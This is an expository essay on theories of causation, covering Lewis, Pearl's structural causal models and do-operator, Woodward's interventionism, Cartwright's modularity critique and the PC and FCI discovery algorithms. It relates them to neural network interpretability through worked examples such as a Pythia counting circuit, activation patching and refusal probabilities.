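Lewis could accept every one of these examples because his theory makes causation transitive even where dependence is not. *Causation as Influence* discusses a series of them, including one in which someone leaves a bomb outside a man's door, and the man finds it, snuffs out the fuse and survives. Lewis concluded that planting the bomb was a cause of the man's survival. He thought this sounds wrong partly because bombs don't generally help people survive, but that is a separate question from what caused what in this case. He added that historians trace causal chains over long periods and conclude that the start caused the end, without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

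Hitchcock accepted the common-sense judgment about the boulder and argued that we can give up transitivity without losing anything. Lewis needed chains of dependence to handle cases with a backup cause, but we can instead ask what would have happened if the cause had been absent and the backup had also stayed inactive.

Another of Hall's examples, which Lewis also accepted, shows why the choice of theory matters for neural networks. Neuron F fires unless neuron E inhibits it. Neuron C stimulates E by way of D, but C also stimulates B, which stops E from firing. So E stays silent and F fires whether or not C fires. Lewis still counts C as a cause of F's firing, because a chain of dependence runs from C to B to E's silence to F. That doesn't help somebody who wants to control F, because switching C on or off makes no difference to F while the other neurons work normally. Hitchcock's view suits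 this purpose better. But the links in Lewis's chain are real, because disabling B while C is firing stops F.

### How Pythia continues a numbered list

Mueller gives an example in which looking only at the final output hid useful information. Pythia 70M, a small language model with about 70 million weights, predicts "4" when given a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. In 2024, Marks and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this prediction. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, only a few of them active at once. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them respond to something a person can recognise.

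The circuit combined a mechanism that copies earlier elements of a list with one that promotes the next item in a sequence. The feature for the next item, in the attention part of layer 3, had no incoming connections in the circuit because the method kept only links that mattered to the final prediction.

Mueller reran the same method with the activation of the layer 3 feature as the target, instead of the difference between two possible next tokens. This revealed how the network builds that feature. Layer 0 features detect particular numbers, layer 1 features detect sequences of numbers in any order, and layer 2 features detect increasing sequences. Another chain starts with features for all commas and narrows to commas inside lists of numbers. The new circuit also showed that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, although the original analysis had described it as covering ordered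 lists more generally.

This example covers one feature in one very small model, and Mueller labelled the parts by hand after looking at what activates them and which tokens they promote. Still, it shows that the choice of output measure can leave a whole stage of the computation out of the circuit. Someone trying to predict how the model would handle lists of weekdays, for example, would learn more from the second circuit than from the first.

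But keeping every local link would make the number of features grow very quickly, the search take longer, and the result too large to understand. Even the small succession circuit included features for numbers inside a particular citation format, which may only reflect how many such citations the test texts contained. Mueller therefore recommends keeping some local links, preferring those that help most to shorten the description of what the network does, and testing the result on data that differs from the original in controlled ways. For editing or pruning a model, it may be enough to keep the components that change the output. In either case, an arrow from A to B and another from B to C do not show that C depends on A, which has to be tested separately.

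## Pearl: structural models and interventions

For each quantity, Pearl writes an equation that computes it from its causes. When we imagine that a barometer had not fallen, these equations determine what else would change and what would stay the same. Lewis instead relies on overall similarity between worlds to decide this. *The Foundations of Causal Inference* (Pearl 2010) describes Pearl's models as a generalisation of those that economists and social scientists used in the 1950s and 1960s.

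### The parts of a structural causal model

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a structural causal model by four things:

- **Outside factors (U):** quantities that affect the system but that the model does not explain.
- **Variables (V):** the quantities that the model does explain.
- **Equations:** one for each variable, which computes it from outside factors and other variables. The other variables in the equation are its direct causes, or parents.
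- **A probability distribution over the outside factors.**

All the randomness comes from the outside factors. Once they have their values, the equations determine every other variable, provided no variable affects itself through a loop.

For example, someone rolls two dice, U₁ and U₂, and reports only the sum X and the difference Y:

X ← U₁ + U₂, Y ← U₁ − U₂

The arrows show that each equation runs in one direction, from causes to effect. As with Papineau's equations for blood pressure, rewriting them can change their causal meaning but none of the correlations. Here is a harder case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*:

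Y = aX + U, Z = bX + cY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = (b + ac)X + (cU + V). The new pair predicts the same values of X, Y and Z as the old one, but changing Y from outside would change Z only under the old pair. Papineau would reject the new pair because its leftover terms, U and cU + V, are not independent. Pearl allows such shared outside factors, so he instead tells the two systems apart by asking what would happen if somebody changed Y.

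### The do-operator

To work out the result of do(X = x), Pearl replaces the equation for X with X ← x and keeps the other equations and the distribution over the outside factors the same. Then he solves the equations as usual.

In the dice game, if we see that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is certainly 0. Now suppose the person reporting the sum always says 2, whatever the dice show. The difference is then 0 only when the dice match, which happens one time in six:

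P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1, but P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6

According to Bareinboim and colleagues, economists were already representing interventions as changes to equations in the 1940s, and Strotz and Wold called the operation "wiping out" in 1960. Pearl credits a lecture that Peter Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991, in which a slide showed how a causal diagram changes when somebody manipulates a variable. Pearl combined this idea with deterministic equations.

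### A drug that seems to work

Confounding is the usual reason seeing and doing give different answers. Two variables are confounded when something else affects both of them. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented medical example in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the other patients do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of those without it. Resistant patients always survive if they take the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Patients without resistance always die if they take it, and 30% of them survive without it.

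The doctors can see blood pressure but not resistance, so this is what their records show:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Take the drug | Survive with it | Survive without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 10% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Overall, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who didn't. But if the doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who take it are resistant.

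Let X be the drug, Y survival and Z high blood pressure. A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In this one, resistance affects both Z and Y, and Z affects X. So there is a path from the drug to survival that has nothing to do with what the drug does: back from X to Z, back from Z to resistance, and forward to Y. Pearl calls this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into X. If a set of measured variables Z blocks all such paths, and X affects none of these variables, the back-door adjustment formula gives the effect of X:

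P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

In words, find the survival rate at each level of blood pressure and average the rates, giving each level its share of all patients:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 × 0.2375 + 0.0164 × 0.7625 = 0.25

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.7 × 0.2375 + 0.3066 × 0.7625 = 0.40

The misleading figure of 74% averages the same two survival rates, 100% and 1.6%, but weights them by how common high blood pressure was among people who took the drug, which was 74%. The formula corrects only these weights. It does not use resistance, which the doctors could not observe.

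### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if every model that fits both the data and the stated assumptions gives the same value for it. The effect of the drug is identifiable because the doctors recorded blood pressure and we assumed a particular diagram. If they had recorded only who took the drug and who survived, models with very different effects could fit the records equally well, no matter how many patients were included.

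Another example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how this happens. The outside factor U is a fair coin, the outside factor W is 1 three times out of four, and X simply copies U. The equation for Y has two branches:

- If X = U, then Y is 1 when exactly one of X and W is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- If X ≠ U, then Y = δ, where δ is 0 in one model and 1 in the other.

X always equals U in normal operation, so the second branch never runs and the two models produce the same data. An intervention that sets X to 1 activates the second branch whenever U is 0. The probability that Y is 1 is then 1/8 in one model and 5/8 in the other. Both models have the same diagram, so knowing the correct diagram and the data is not always enough to predict the effect of an intervention.

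In a large class of models, the diagram and the observed probabilities determine the result of every intervention. In these models, the outside factors that affect different variables are independent, so there is no hidden confounding. Bareinboim and colleagues add, however, that most real situations violate this condition. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write in *Causal Inference* that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis.

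### Three rungs

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which he calls the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues illustrate them with a model that refuses some requests:

1. **Association (seeing):** do certain activations predict that the model will refuse?
2. **Intervention (doing):** if somebody sets those activations, does the model refuse more often?
3. **Counterfactual (imagining):** a user got round the model's refusal with a particular prompt. Which change to the activations would have made it refuse that time?

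One can use a complete structural causal model to answer all three kinds of question, but data from only one rung are usually not enough to answer questions on the rungs above. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this as the causal hierarchy theorem. If a structural causal model is picked at random from any smooth distribution over models, the probability is zero that its lower rungs determine everything on a higher one.

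For the first two rungs, the result holds without exception. Whenever variables are statistically dependent, one can build a rival model that produces the same data but in which a single hidden factor determines them all, so intervening on one never changes another. If the variables are all independent, one can instead add an effect that does not show up in the data. For the second and third rungs, the proof changes what a few cases would have done under different interventions while keeping the overall results of every experiment the same.

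The theorem still allows causal inference, but only with assumptions beyond the data. We computed the drug's effect, a second-rung quantity, from first-rung data by assuming a diagram. The word "almost" allows exceptions, and these may not be rare among real systems, which aren't drawn at random. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that the rungs can collapse into one another when the relationship between variables is deterministic, and a neural network is deterministic in the relevant way.

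### Two models that no experiment can separate

The gap between the second and third rungs is harder to see than the one between correlation and causation. Let U be a fair coin that nobody can observe. X is 1 if a patient gets a treatment, which the researchers decide with a separate coin, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. Here are two models:

- Model one: Y = U
- Model two: Y = X XOR U

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In model one, the treatment does nothing. In model two, it decides every case, because half of the patients recover only with the treatment and the other half recover only without it. But in both models,

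P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2

A trial of any size would therefore find no difference between treated and untreated patients, whichever model is true.

Suppose a patient got the treatment and recovered, so X = 1 and Y = 1. Pearl uses three steps to determine whether this patient would have recovered without the treatment. Abduction uses what happened to work out the outside factors. Action replaces the equation for X, as in any intervention. Prediction solves the changed equations with the outside factors from the first step.

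| Step | Model one | Model two |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction | Y = U and Y = 1, so U = 1 | 1 XOR U = 1, so U = 0 |
| Action | Set X = 0, keep U = 1 | Set X = 0, keep U = 0 |
| Prediction | Y = 1: the patient recovers anyway | Y = 0 XOR 0 = 0: the patient does not recover |

The models imply opposite answers about whether the treatment cured this patient. We could find out directly only by going back and withholding the treatment from the same patient with the same U. If we could see how the coin landed, a single patient would be enough to decide between the models.

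Abduction often leaves several possible values for the outside factors, so one updates their probabilities to fit what happened and averages over them. In the drug example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 89% would have died if they had taken it. So the doctors were choosing well, although giving the drug to everybody would have killed many patients. The average effect shows only that the drug does harm overall, not whether the doctors chose well.

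### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

For Pearl, an intervention is a change to the equations, and it doesn't matter how anybody carries it out. The philosopher James Woodward asked what a real process must be like to count as one. His interventionism holds that X causes Y if some proper intervention on X would change Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, which he wrote himself, he gives four conditions for I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

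1. I alone determines X, so that the usual causes of X no longer affect it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

A doctor who hands out a useless pill may still help patients because they expect to get better, which violates the second condition. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial by hand based on the real air pressure violates the third. The dial will still predict storms even though it has no influence on them.

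Activation patching on a fixed prompt meets all four conditions for the activation it replaces. A researcher can still violate the third condition by comparing different prompts. Suppose a safety system strengthens the refusal direction only on prompts that look dangerous. The model will refuse those prompts more often, but it might have done so anyway. Running each prompt with and without the change removes this problem.

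Strengthening a direction and patching also differ on the first condition. To strengthen a direction, the researcher adds a fixed amount to whatever the network computed, so the activation still responds to its usual causes. Frederick Eberhardt and Scheines call this a soft intervention, and the encyclopedia's example is an experiment that gives people income on top of what they already earn. Soft interventions can also reveal causes if the added amount is unrelated to the variable's usual causes.

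All four conditions mention causes, so Woodward's theory cannot reduce causation to something else, as Lewis hoped to do. Critics have called the theory circular. Woodward replies that to check whether I is an intervention on X, we need to know about other causal relationships but not about whether X causes Y. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from an experiment, but it means an experimenter always starts with some causal knowledge.

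Woodward's theory and Lewis's also disagree about some cases. Suppose that Y is 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and that X is in fact 1.5. Lewis's theory makes the statement "If X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" true, because the closest world in which X lies in that range is the actual one, but Woodward's makes it false, because setting X to most values in that range would not make Y 3. Someone who wants to know how strongly to push a network's activations along a direction needs Woodward's answer.

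The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull without affecting the tides by some other route. Woodward still accepts the causal claim, because we can use Newton's theory to work out what would happen if only the pull changed. Pearl set a different limit on causal claims, writing that if a model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nobody is left outside to intervene. Neural networks are unusually convenient to study in this respect, because researchers can include every part of a network in the model and still intervene from outside.

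### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

Woodward's 1997 paper *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* connected these ideas to explanation. On his account, we explain an event by showing how it depends on other things, so that we can say what would have happened if they had been different. "The glass broke because it fell" is a poor explanation by this standard. It improves if we add from what height, and onto what surface, the glass could have fallen without breaking. A generalisation can explain an event in this way only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions.

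*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) adopts this kind of explanation for neural networks. A network's weights contain the answer to every what-if question about it, but not in a form that people can understand. So an explanation has to use terms that a person can follow, and it will usually cover fewer of these questions than the weights do.

### Can each equation change alone?

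The do-operator replaces one equation and keeps the rest. This assumes modularity, meaning that one mechanism can be changed without disturbing the others. In *Modularity*, Cartwright argues against Pearl, Woodward and others that "we can have causality without modularity", and she says in the subtitle that modularity generally does fail.

A mechanical clock illustrates the difficulty. The spring drives the minute hand and the hour hand, and we can write one equation for each. If the two hands share a gear, replacing that gear to change one equation also changes the other. A defender of modularity can answer that we could still pull off the hour hand, or that the model should include the shared gear as its own variable. Those answers work for the clock, but other systems may not have parts that can be changed separately, and such systems would still have causes.

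Daniel Hausman and Woodward (1999) had defended a related principle, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, a variable is statistically independent, given its direct causes, of everything it does not affect. They argued that the condition is implicit in the idea that causes can be used to manipulate their effects, so anyone who rejects the condition must also reject that idea. Their argument used modularity as a premise, which is why Cartwright attacked both principles.

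In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) conceded that Cartwright's criticism had exposed gaps and rebuilt their central argument, but they did not accept all of her objections. A second paper, *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), added that violations of the condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that Hausman and Woodward's proof is invalid. She also argued that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, and does not concern using causes to manipulate effects.

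Hausman and Woodward's replies make a good case that experimenters normally expect modularity, but they do not show that every causal system has it. In a neural network, modularity holds for activations by construction, because the program computes each activation in a separate step and overwriting one leaves the instructions for all the others intact.

Modularity can fail for weights. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens at the start and to compute the logits at the end, so editing that matrix changes both steps. An attention head also uses the same weights at every position in the text, so editing them changes its computation at every position. Modularity may also fail for the steps of an algorithm that a network is thought to implement. If "find the names" and "drop the repeated one" rely on overlapping components, it may be impossible to change one step without changing the other.

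### The toy network as a structural causal model

The toy network has one outside factor, the input that somebody feeds into it:

X ← U, M ← X, B ← X(1 − M), R ← X, Y ← M + B, with P(U = 1) = 1/2

To set M to 0, we replace its equation by M ← 0. The backup unit then takes over, so the output is still 1 in half of the runs. The same procedure gives the other results in this table:

| Condition | P(Y = 1) when we see it | P(Y = 1) when we set it |
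|---|---|---|
| M = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| M = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| R = 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

X confounds R and Y because it affects both. Adjusting for X, as with blood pressure, would require the probability that Y is 1 when R is 1 and X is 0. Records of normal runs can't provide this probability, because R is never 1 when X is 0 in those runs. A researcher with full access to the network doesn't need the adjustment formula, because they can set R to 1 on input 0 and read the output.

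Bareinboim and colleagues point out that anyone who knows the equations can compute any causal quantity directly or by simulation. Researchers use adjustment formulas and proofs of identifiability when they don't have the equations.

Full access also removes the obstacle in the example of the two coin models. The outside factors of a network are its input and, if it picks tokens at random, the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices). A researcher who has recorded both can skip the abduction step, rerun the same prompt with the same seed and one activation changed, and see what would have happened. Once the input and the seed are fixed, every result has probability 0 or 1, so no hidden randomness remains that two models could represent differently. Joshi and colleagues still regard most counterfactual claims in interpretability as hard to verify.

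The seed matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a model refuses a request with probability 0.6, and that ablating some component lowers this to 0.4. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 and could use it in either of two ways:

- **Fixed order:** it always refuses if the number is below the probability of refusing.
- **Likeliest first:** it gives the lower part of the range to whichever response is more probable.

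Both programs refuse in 60% of normal runs and in 40% of ablated ones. Under either program, the model refuses in a normal run when the number is below 0.6. With the fixed order, the ablated model refuses when the number is below 0.4, so it would still have refused in two thirds of the runs in which the normal model refused. With the likeliest response first, the ablated model complies when the number is below 0.6, so it would have complied in all of those runs. The network and its probabilities are the same in both cases, so a claim about what a model would have written on a particular occasion is also a claim about the program that picks its tokens.

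Researchers choose the last part of the structural causal model, the distribution over the outside factors, when they select prompts. In the toy network, setting M to 1 instead of 0 raises the output by 1/2 when averaged over both inputs. If a share p of the inputs were 1, the average effect would be 1 − p. The entire effect comes from runs on input 0, where M is 1 only when someone sets it to 1.

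## Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines: causal structure from statistical independence

Pearl's adjustment formula gives a drug's effect from hospital records, but only if the causal diagram is already known. In *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993, second edition 2000), Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, three philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out when the diagram, or part of it, can be inferred from the records. They had noticed that statistics textbooks warn readers not to infer causes without an experiment, yet economists, epidemiologists and engineers buy the books to help them do so. They wanted a theory of when such inferences are reliable.

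Experiments are not always possible. For example, Scheines points out in *Computation and Causation* that nobody can infect a random half of a group of people with HIV to find out whether it causes AIDS.

### From tetrads to graphs

The work began in 1982, when Scheines was Glymour's graduate student. They started from a regularity that the psychologist Charles Spearman had used in 1904 to argue for a single general intelligence. Suppose one hidden factor affects the scores on four tests and nothing else connects them. If the tests correlate with the factor by a, b, c and d, and all effects are linear, then tests 1 and 2 correlate by ab, tests 3 and 4 by cd, and so on. It follows that

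ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = (ab)(cd) = (ac)(bd) = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄

whatever the four numbers are. Statisticians call this a vanishing tetrad difference. Many other causal structures do not imply it, so the correlations contain some information about the structure.

Scheines recalls that he and Glymour would work through an example several times and get a different answer each time. He learned to program so that a computer could do the calculations, and the project's software was eventually called TETRAD. By 1987 the group knew in general which linear models imply such equalities. In 1988 they found Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which connected graphs with statistical independence whether or not the effects were linear.

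Any such program has a huge number of candidate graphs to choose from. There are four possibilities for each pair of variables, which can have no arrow between them, an arrow in either direction, or both arrows. With n variables there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and so 4 to the power n(n − 1)/2 graphs. That makes 64 graphs for three variables and about 4.7 × 10²¹ for nine. Excluding graphs with feedback loops still leaves far too many to try one by one.

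### The two conditions

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used two conditions to connect graphs with probabilities. Both apply to graphs without loops, and to sets of variables that include every common cause of two or more of their members.

- **The causal Markov condition:** given its direct causes, each variable is statistically independent of all the other variables except its own effects, direct or indirect.
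- **The faithfulness condition:** the only independences in the data are those that follow from applying the causal Markov condition to the graph.

Under the causal Markov condition, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Spirtes and colleagues proved that the causal Markov condition holds whenever each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own outside factor, and these outside factors are independent of one another. Structural causal models without hidden confounding meet these requirements.

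The faithfulness condition is needed because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, and so fits any data. Without some further assumption, a researcher could never conclude that an arrow is missing.

### Chains, forks and colliders

When three variables are connected by two arrows, the arrows can form a chain, a fork or a collider.

**Chain (A → B → C).** In *Learning Causes* (1998), Glymour borrows a story about English villages where more unmarried people meant fewer field mice. The unmarried people kept cats, and the cats ate the mice. If we compare only villages with the same number of cats, the number of unmarried people no longer helps predict the number of mice.

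**Fork (A ← B → C).** Smoking unfiltered cigarettes turns fingers yellow and causes lung cancer. Yellow fingers predict cancer in the whole population, but not among people who smoke the same amount.

**Collider (A → B ← C).** A car needs a charged battery and fuel to start. Suppose the battery is dead on 10% of mornings and the tank is empty on 10%, independently, and that the car fails to start only for these reasons. It then fails on 19% of mornings. When it fails, the tank is empty with probability 0.1/0.19, or 53%. If the driver finds that the battery is fine, this probability rises to 100%, and if the battery is dead, it falls back to 10%. Battery and fuel are therefore independent across all mornings but dependent among the mornings when the car fails.

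| Structure | A and C overall | A and C when B is held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B ← C | dependent | independent |
| A ← B → C | dependent | independent |
| A → B ← C | independent | dependent |

"Held fixed" here means that we compare cases with the same value of B, without changing anything. Three of the four structures produce the same pattern, so we cannot tell them apart with these tests. The collider produces a different pattern, from which we can infer the direction of both arrows without an experiment or a record of what happened first.

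In a larger graph, two variables may be connected by several paths, where a path can run with or against the arrows. Pearl's rule for such graphs is d-separation. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of these is true:

- The path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in S.
- The path has a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in S.

Two variables are d-separated given S if S blocks every path between them. The collider's effects matter because they are evidence about the collider. For example, if a driver is often late on mornings when the car fails, battery and fuel are also dependent among the late mornings. Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Pearl proved that the independences given by d-separation are exactly those that follow from the causal Markov condition.

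### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, infers a graph from independences. If we add a fourth variable to the car example, the variables are the battery (B), the fuel (F), whether the car starts (S) and whether the driver gets to work on time (T). Other things, such as a worn starter motor or heavy traffic, sometimes also affect S and T. The true graph is B → S ← F with S → T.

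Somebody who doesn't know this collects data on many mornings and finds a pattern that Glymour discusses in the abstract. B and F are independent, B and F are both independent of T when S is held fixed, and there are no other independences. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. **Complete graph.** Link every pair, without arrowheads: B–F, B–S, B–T, F–S, F–T and S–T.
2. **Removal.** Remove the link between any two variables that are independent. This removes B–F. Next, test the remaining pairs while holding one neighbour fixed. This removes B–T and F–T, because holding S fixed makes each pair independent. Then hold two neighbours fixed, which removes nothing more. The links B–S, F–S and S–T remain.
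3. **Colliders.** Find each case in which two unlinked variables are both linked to a third. If the pair became independent without holding the third variable fixed, the third is a collider. B and F were independent without holding S fixed, so B → S ← F. But B and T became independent only when S was held fixed, so S is not a collider between them.
4. **Propagation.** Work out which other arrowheads must follow. If T pointed to S, S would be a collider between B and T, which step 3 excluded. So S → T.

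The algorithm has recovered the whole graph from observations, without anyone experimenting on the car or telling the program that starting the car comes before getting to work.

The search is fast because it holds only current neighbours fixed. With 100 variables, each pair has 2⁹⁸ sets of other variables that could be held fixed, but if most variables have few direct causes, the early tests remove most of the links. According to Spirtes and colleagues, their procedures can then handle a hundred variables or more, given a large enough sample. Glymour reports that algorithms recovered most of a 37-variable model of emergency medicine from associations alone. The data came from a simulation of that model, so this was a good test of the search but no evidence that real hospitals satisfy the two conditions.

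### Graphs that the data cannot separate

If nobody had recorded the fuel, the algorithm would have produced B–S–T with no arrowheads. The chain fits the data in either direction, and so does the fork with S in the middle. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links and the same colliders whose two causes are not linked to each other. In the worst case, every variable is linked to every other. Four such variables can be put in 24 causal orders, each giving a different graph, and all 24 graphs are equivalent.

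The output of PC therefore represents a whole class of graphs. It has an arrowhead where all the graphs in the class agree on a link's direction, and a plain link elsewhere. Recording more variables can narrow the class. Suppose B and S are correlated and we don't know which causes which. If a third variable, such as fuel, is correlated with S but not with B, then S is a collider, so B causes S. Papineau cites a theorem from the book which implies that some possible further variable would always settle the order, though he adds that such a variable may not actually exist.

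### Hidden common causes

PC assumes that the data include all common causes, which researchers can seldom be sure of. The FCI algorithm (for "fast causal inference") drops this assumption. It needs more tests, since holding a pair's neighbours fixed may no longer be enough to separate them. Its output marks the end of a link with a circle if the data leave open whether there is an arrowhead. For the car, the result is:

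B o→ S ←o F, S → T

The link between B and S now means only that S does not cause B. The battery may affect whether the car starts, or something hidden may affect both.

But the arrow from S to T has no circle. Suppose that unrecorded cold weather affected both whether the car started and whether the driver was on time. S would then be a collider on the path B → S ← weather → T, and holding S fixed would make B and T dependent, but in the data they are independent when S is held fixed. So under the two conditions, S causes T and nothing hidden confounds them, and the difference in punctuality between mornings when the car starts and mornings when it doesn't is entirely an effect of starting.

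This case is the best argument for the whole approach. Given assumptions that anyone can inspect, observations exclude hidden confounding, which most people think only a randomised experiment can do.

Observations can also show that a hidden cause exists. Glymour gives an abstract pattern for this, which we can illustrate with pairs of classmates from many schools. We record how long each student slept and what mark they got. Each student's sleep is correlated with their own mark but not with their classmate's sleep or mark, while the two classmates' marks are correlated with each other.

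The first student's sleep is independent of the second student's mark, so the first student's mark is a collider and cannot be a cause of the second mark. The same reasoning with the students swapped shows that the second mark does not cause the first. Since the marks are correlated, an unrecorded factor must affect both, such as a shared teacher.

### Manipulation as a change to the graph

Once researchers have a graph, they can use it to predict what a policy would do. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a smoking ban in a population where drinking affects smoking and both affect cancer. They add a variable for the policy, with an arrow to smoking. A fully effective ban removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, because drinkers no longer smoke more than other people. A policy that only makes smoking less likely leaves that arrow in place.

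In both cases, only the factor for smoking changes in the product of probabilities. For a complete ban, this gives the back-door adjustment formula, with drinking as the adjustment variable. It is a case of what Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines call the manipulation theorem, which they proved from the causal Markov condition alone, without assuming the faithfulness condition.

Spirtes's lecture in Uppsala gave Pearl the idea of removing arrows. According to Dong (2025), in *The Philosophy of Science in CMU and Pearl's Theory of Causality*, the two men spoke in the same session, and Spirtes had arrived at the idea by translating Strotz and Wold's changes to equations into changes to a graph. Pearl later wrote that in 1988 he still saw causal relations mainly as a way to organise complicated patterns of probability. The Carnegie Mellon group, for its part, had taken d-separation from Pearl.

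The theorem can lead people to wrong predictions if they misjudge the effects of a policy. A research institute funded by car insurers found that people in small cars died in accidents more often. Others assumed these death rates would stay the same and concluded that a federal policy of making American cars smaller would increase deaths. But the danger of driving a small car depends on how big the other cars are, so the policy would have changed the rates.

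### Objections to the causal Markov condition

Cartwright's best-known counterexample is a factory whose process makes a chemical 80% of the time and, whenever it does so, also makes a pollutant. Given that the process is running, the two should be independent and so appear together 64% of the time, but they appear together 80% of the time.

Spirtes and colleagues answered similar examples in their book. One was a television with a faulty switch, where sound and picture come on together or not at all. Knowing the switch's position does not make sound and picture independent, but knowing whether the circuit is closed does. The example leaves that variable out. Another was a pool shot that may sink two balls. Knowing that there was a collision does not make the two results independent, but knowing the cue ball's exact momentum does.

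Cartwright can insist that nothing inside the factory determines whether the process succeeds, in which case there is no omitted variable to add. Spirtes and colleagues concede that something like this seems to happen in quantum mechanics, where measurements on pairs of particles are correlated in ways that no ordinary common cause can explain. But they ask for an everyday system that behaves like this, and for a reason to think that the systems we study are similar. This is reasonable, because if a process in a real factory failed one time in five, the engineers would look for the reason and expect to find it.

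The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice have both risen over the years, and so are correlated without either causing the other. Spirtes and colleagues treat this as a case of mixed populations, which the statistician Udny Yule described in 1903. Suppose that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, a tenth of all mothers and daughters have it, and nobody inherits it. If we pool father-son and mother-daughter records in equal numbers, 43% of the children whose recorded parent has the trait also have it, compared with 30% of all children.

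In Yule's example, sex is the missing common cause, and the causal Markov condition holds once we include it. For bread and sea levels, the corresponding variable would be the year, which is hard to regard as a cause of anything. Papineau's answer is more natural. He restricts the principle that correlations need a causal explanation to correlations that arise from a certain kind of system of laws, which excludes the correlation between two unrelated trends. In practice, researchers have to remove such trends before they search for causes.

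### When paths cancel

The faithfulness condition is easier to violate. In 1951 Edward Simpson published an imaginary medical example with these survival rates:

| Patients | Survived untreated | Survived treated |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 4 of 7 (57%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Women | 2 of 5 (40%) | 12 of 27 (44%) |
| All | 6 of 12 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The treatment helps both sexes, but women survive less often and are more likely to be treated, so overall the treatment seems to make no difference. If we take these rates as exact, the only graph that satisfies the faithfulness condition is one in which treatment and survival both cause the patient's sex.

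Nobody would believe that graph, and a researcher can tell the program in advance that nothing in the data affects a patient's sex. But often there is no such clue. Take three quantities with independent outside factors e₁ and e₂:

M = 2X + e₁, Y = 3M − 6X + e₂

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3e₁ + e₂, which does not contain X. X affects Y along two paths, but the effects cancel, so X and Y are uncorrelated. PC therefore removes the link between them. Because it did not have to hold M fixed to do so, it makes M a collider: X → M ← Y. The resulting graph misses the direct effect of X on Y and reverses the arrow between M and Y. Someone relying on this graph might try to change M by changing Y, which would have no effect on M.

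Spirtes and colleagues replied with a theorem about linear models. The paths cancel only if the coefficients match exactly, as they do here because 2 × 3 = 6. The combinations that cancel have zero volume in the space of all possible coefficients, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If the coefficients came from any smooth distribution, an exact cancellation would have probability zero.

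This is convincing for systems that nobody designed or regulates. But some systems tend towards cancellation, like the body's temperature control in hot weather. Another of Scheines's examples is taxation, where a higher rate increases revenue directly but also reduces it by slowing the economy. If a government has found the rate that raises the most revenue, the two effects of a small change cancel, because otherwise it could raise more by changing the rate.

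Glymour also mentions that the condition fails in many deterministic systems. Suppose B always equals its cause A and is a direct cause of C. Holding A fixed also fixes B, so B and C are independent given A, even though B causes C. This matters when the system is a neural network.

### How much data is enough?

Approximate cancellation is a bigger problem in practice, as Papineau notes, because researchers have to judge independence from limited samples. If the −6 in the example were −5.9, and X, e₁ and e₂ were normally distributed with variance 1, the faithfulness condition would hold, but X and Y would correlate by only about 0.03. With 1,000 observations, a standard test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about 83% of the time, and the researcher would probably get the wrong graph. Detecting it 90% of the time would take about 10,500 observations. With a coefficient of −5.99,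 it would take about a million.

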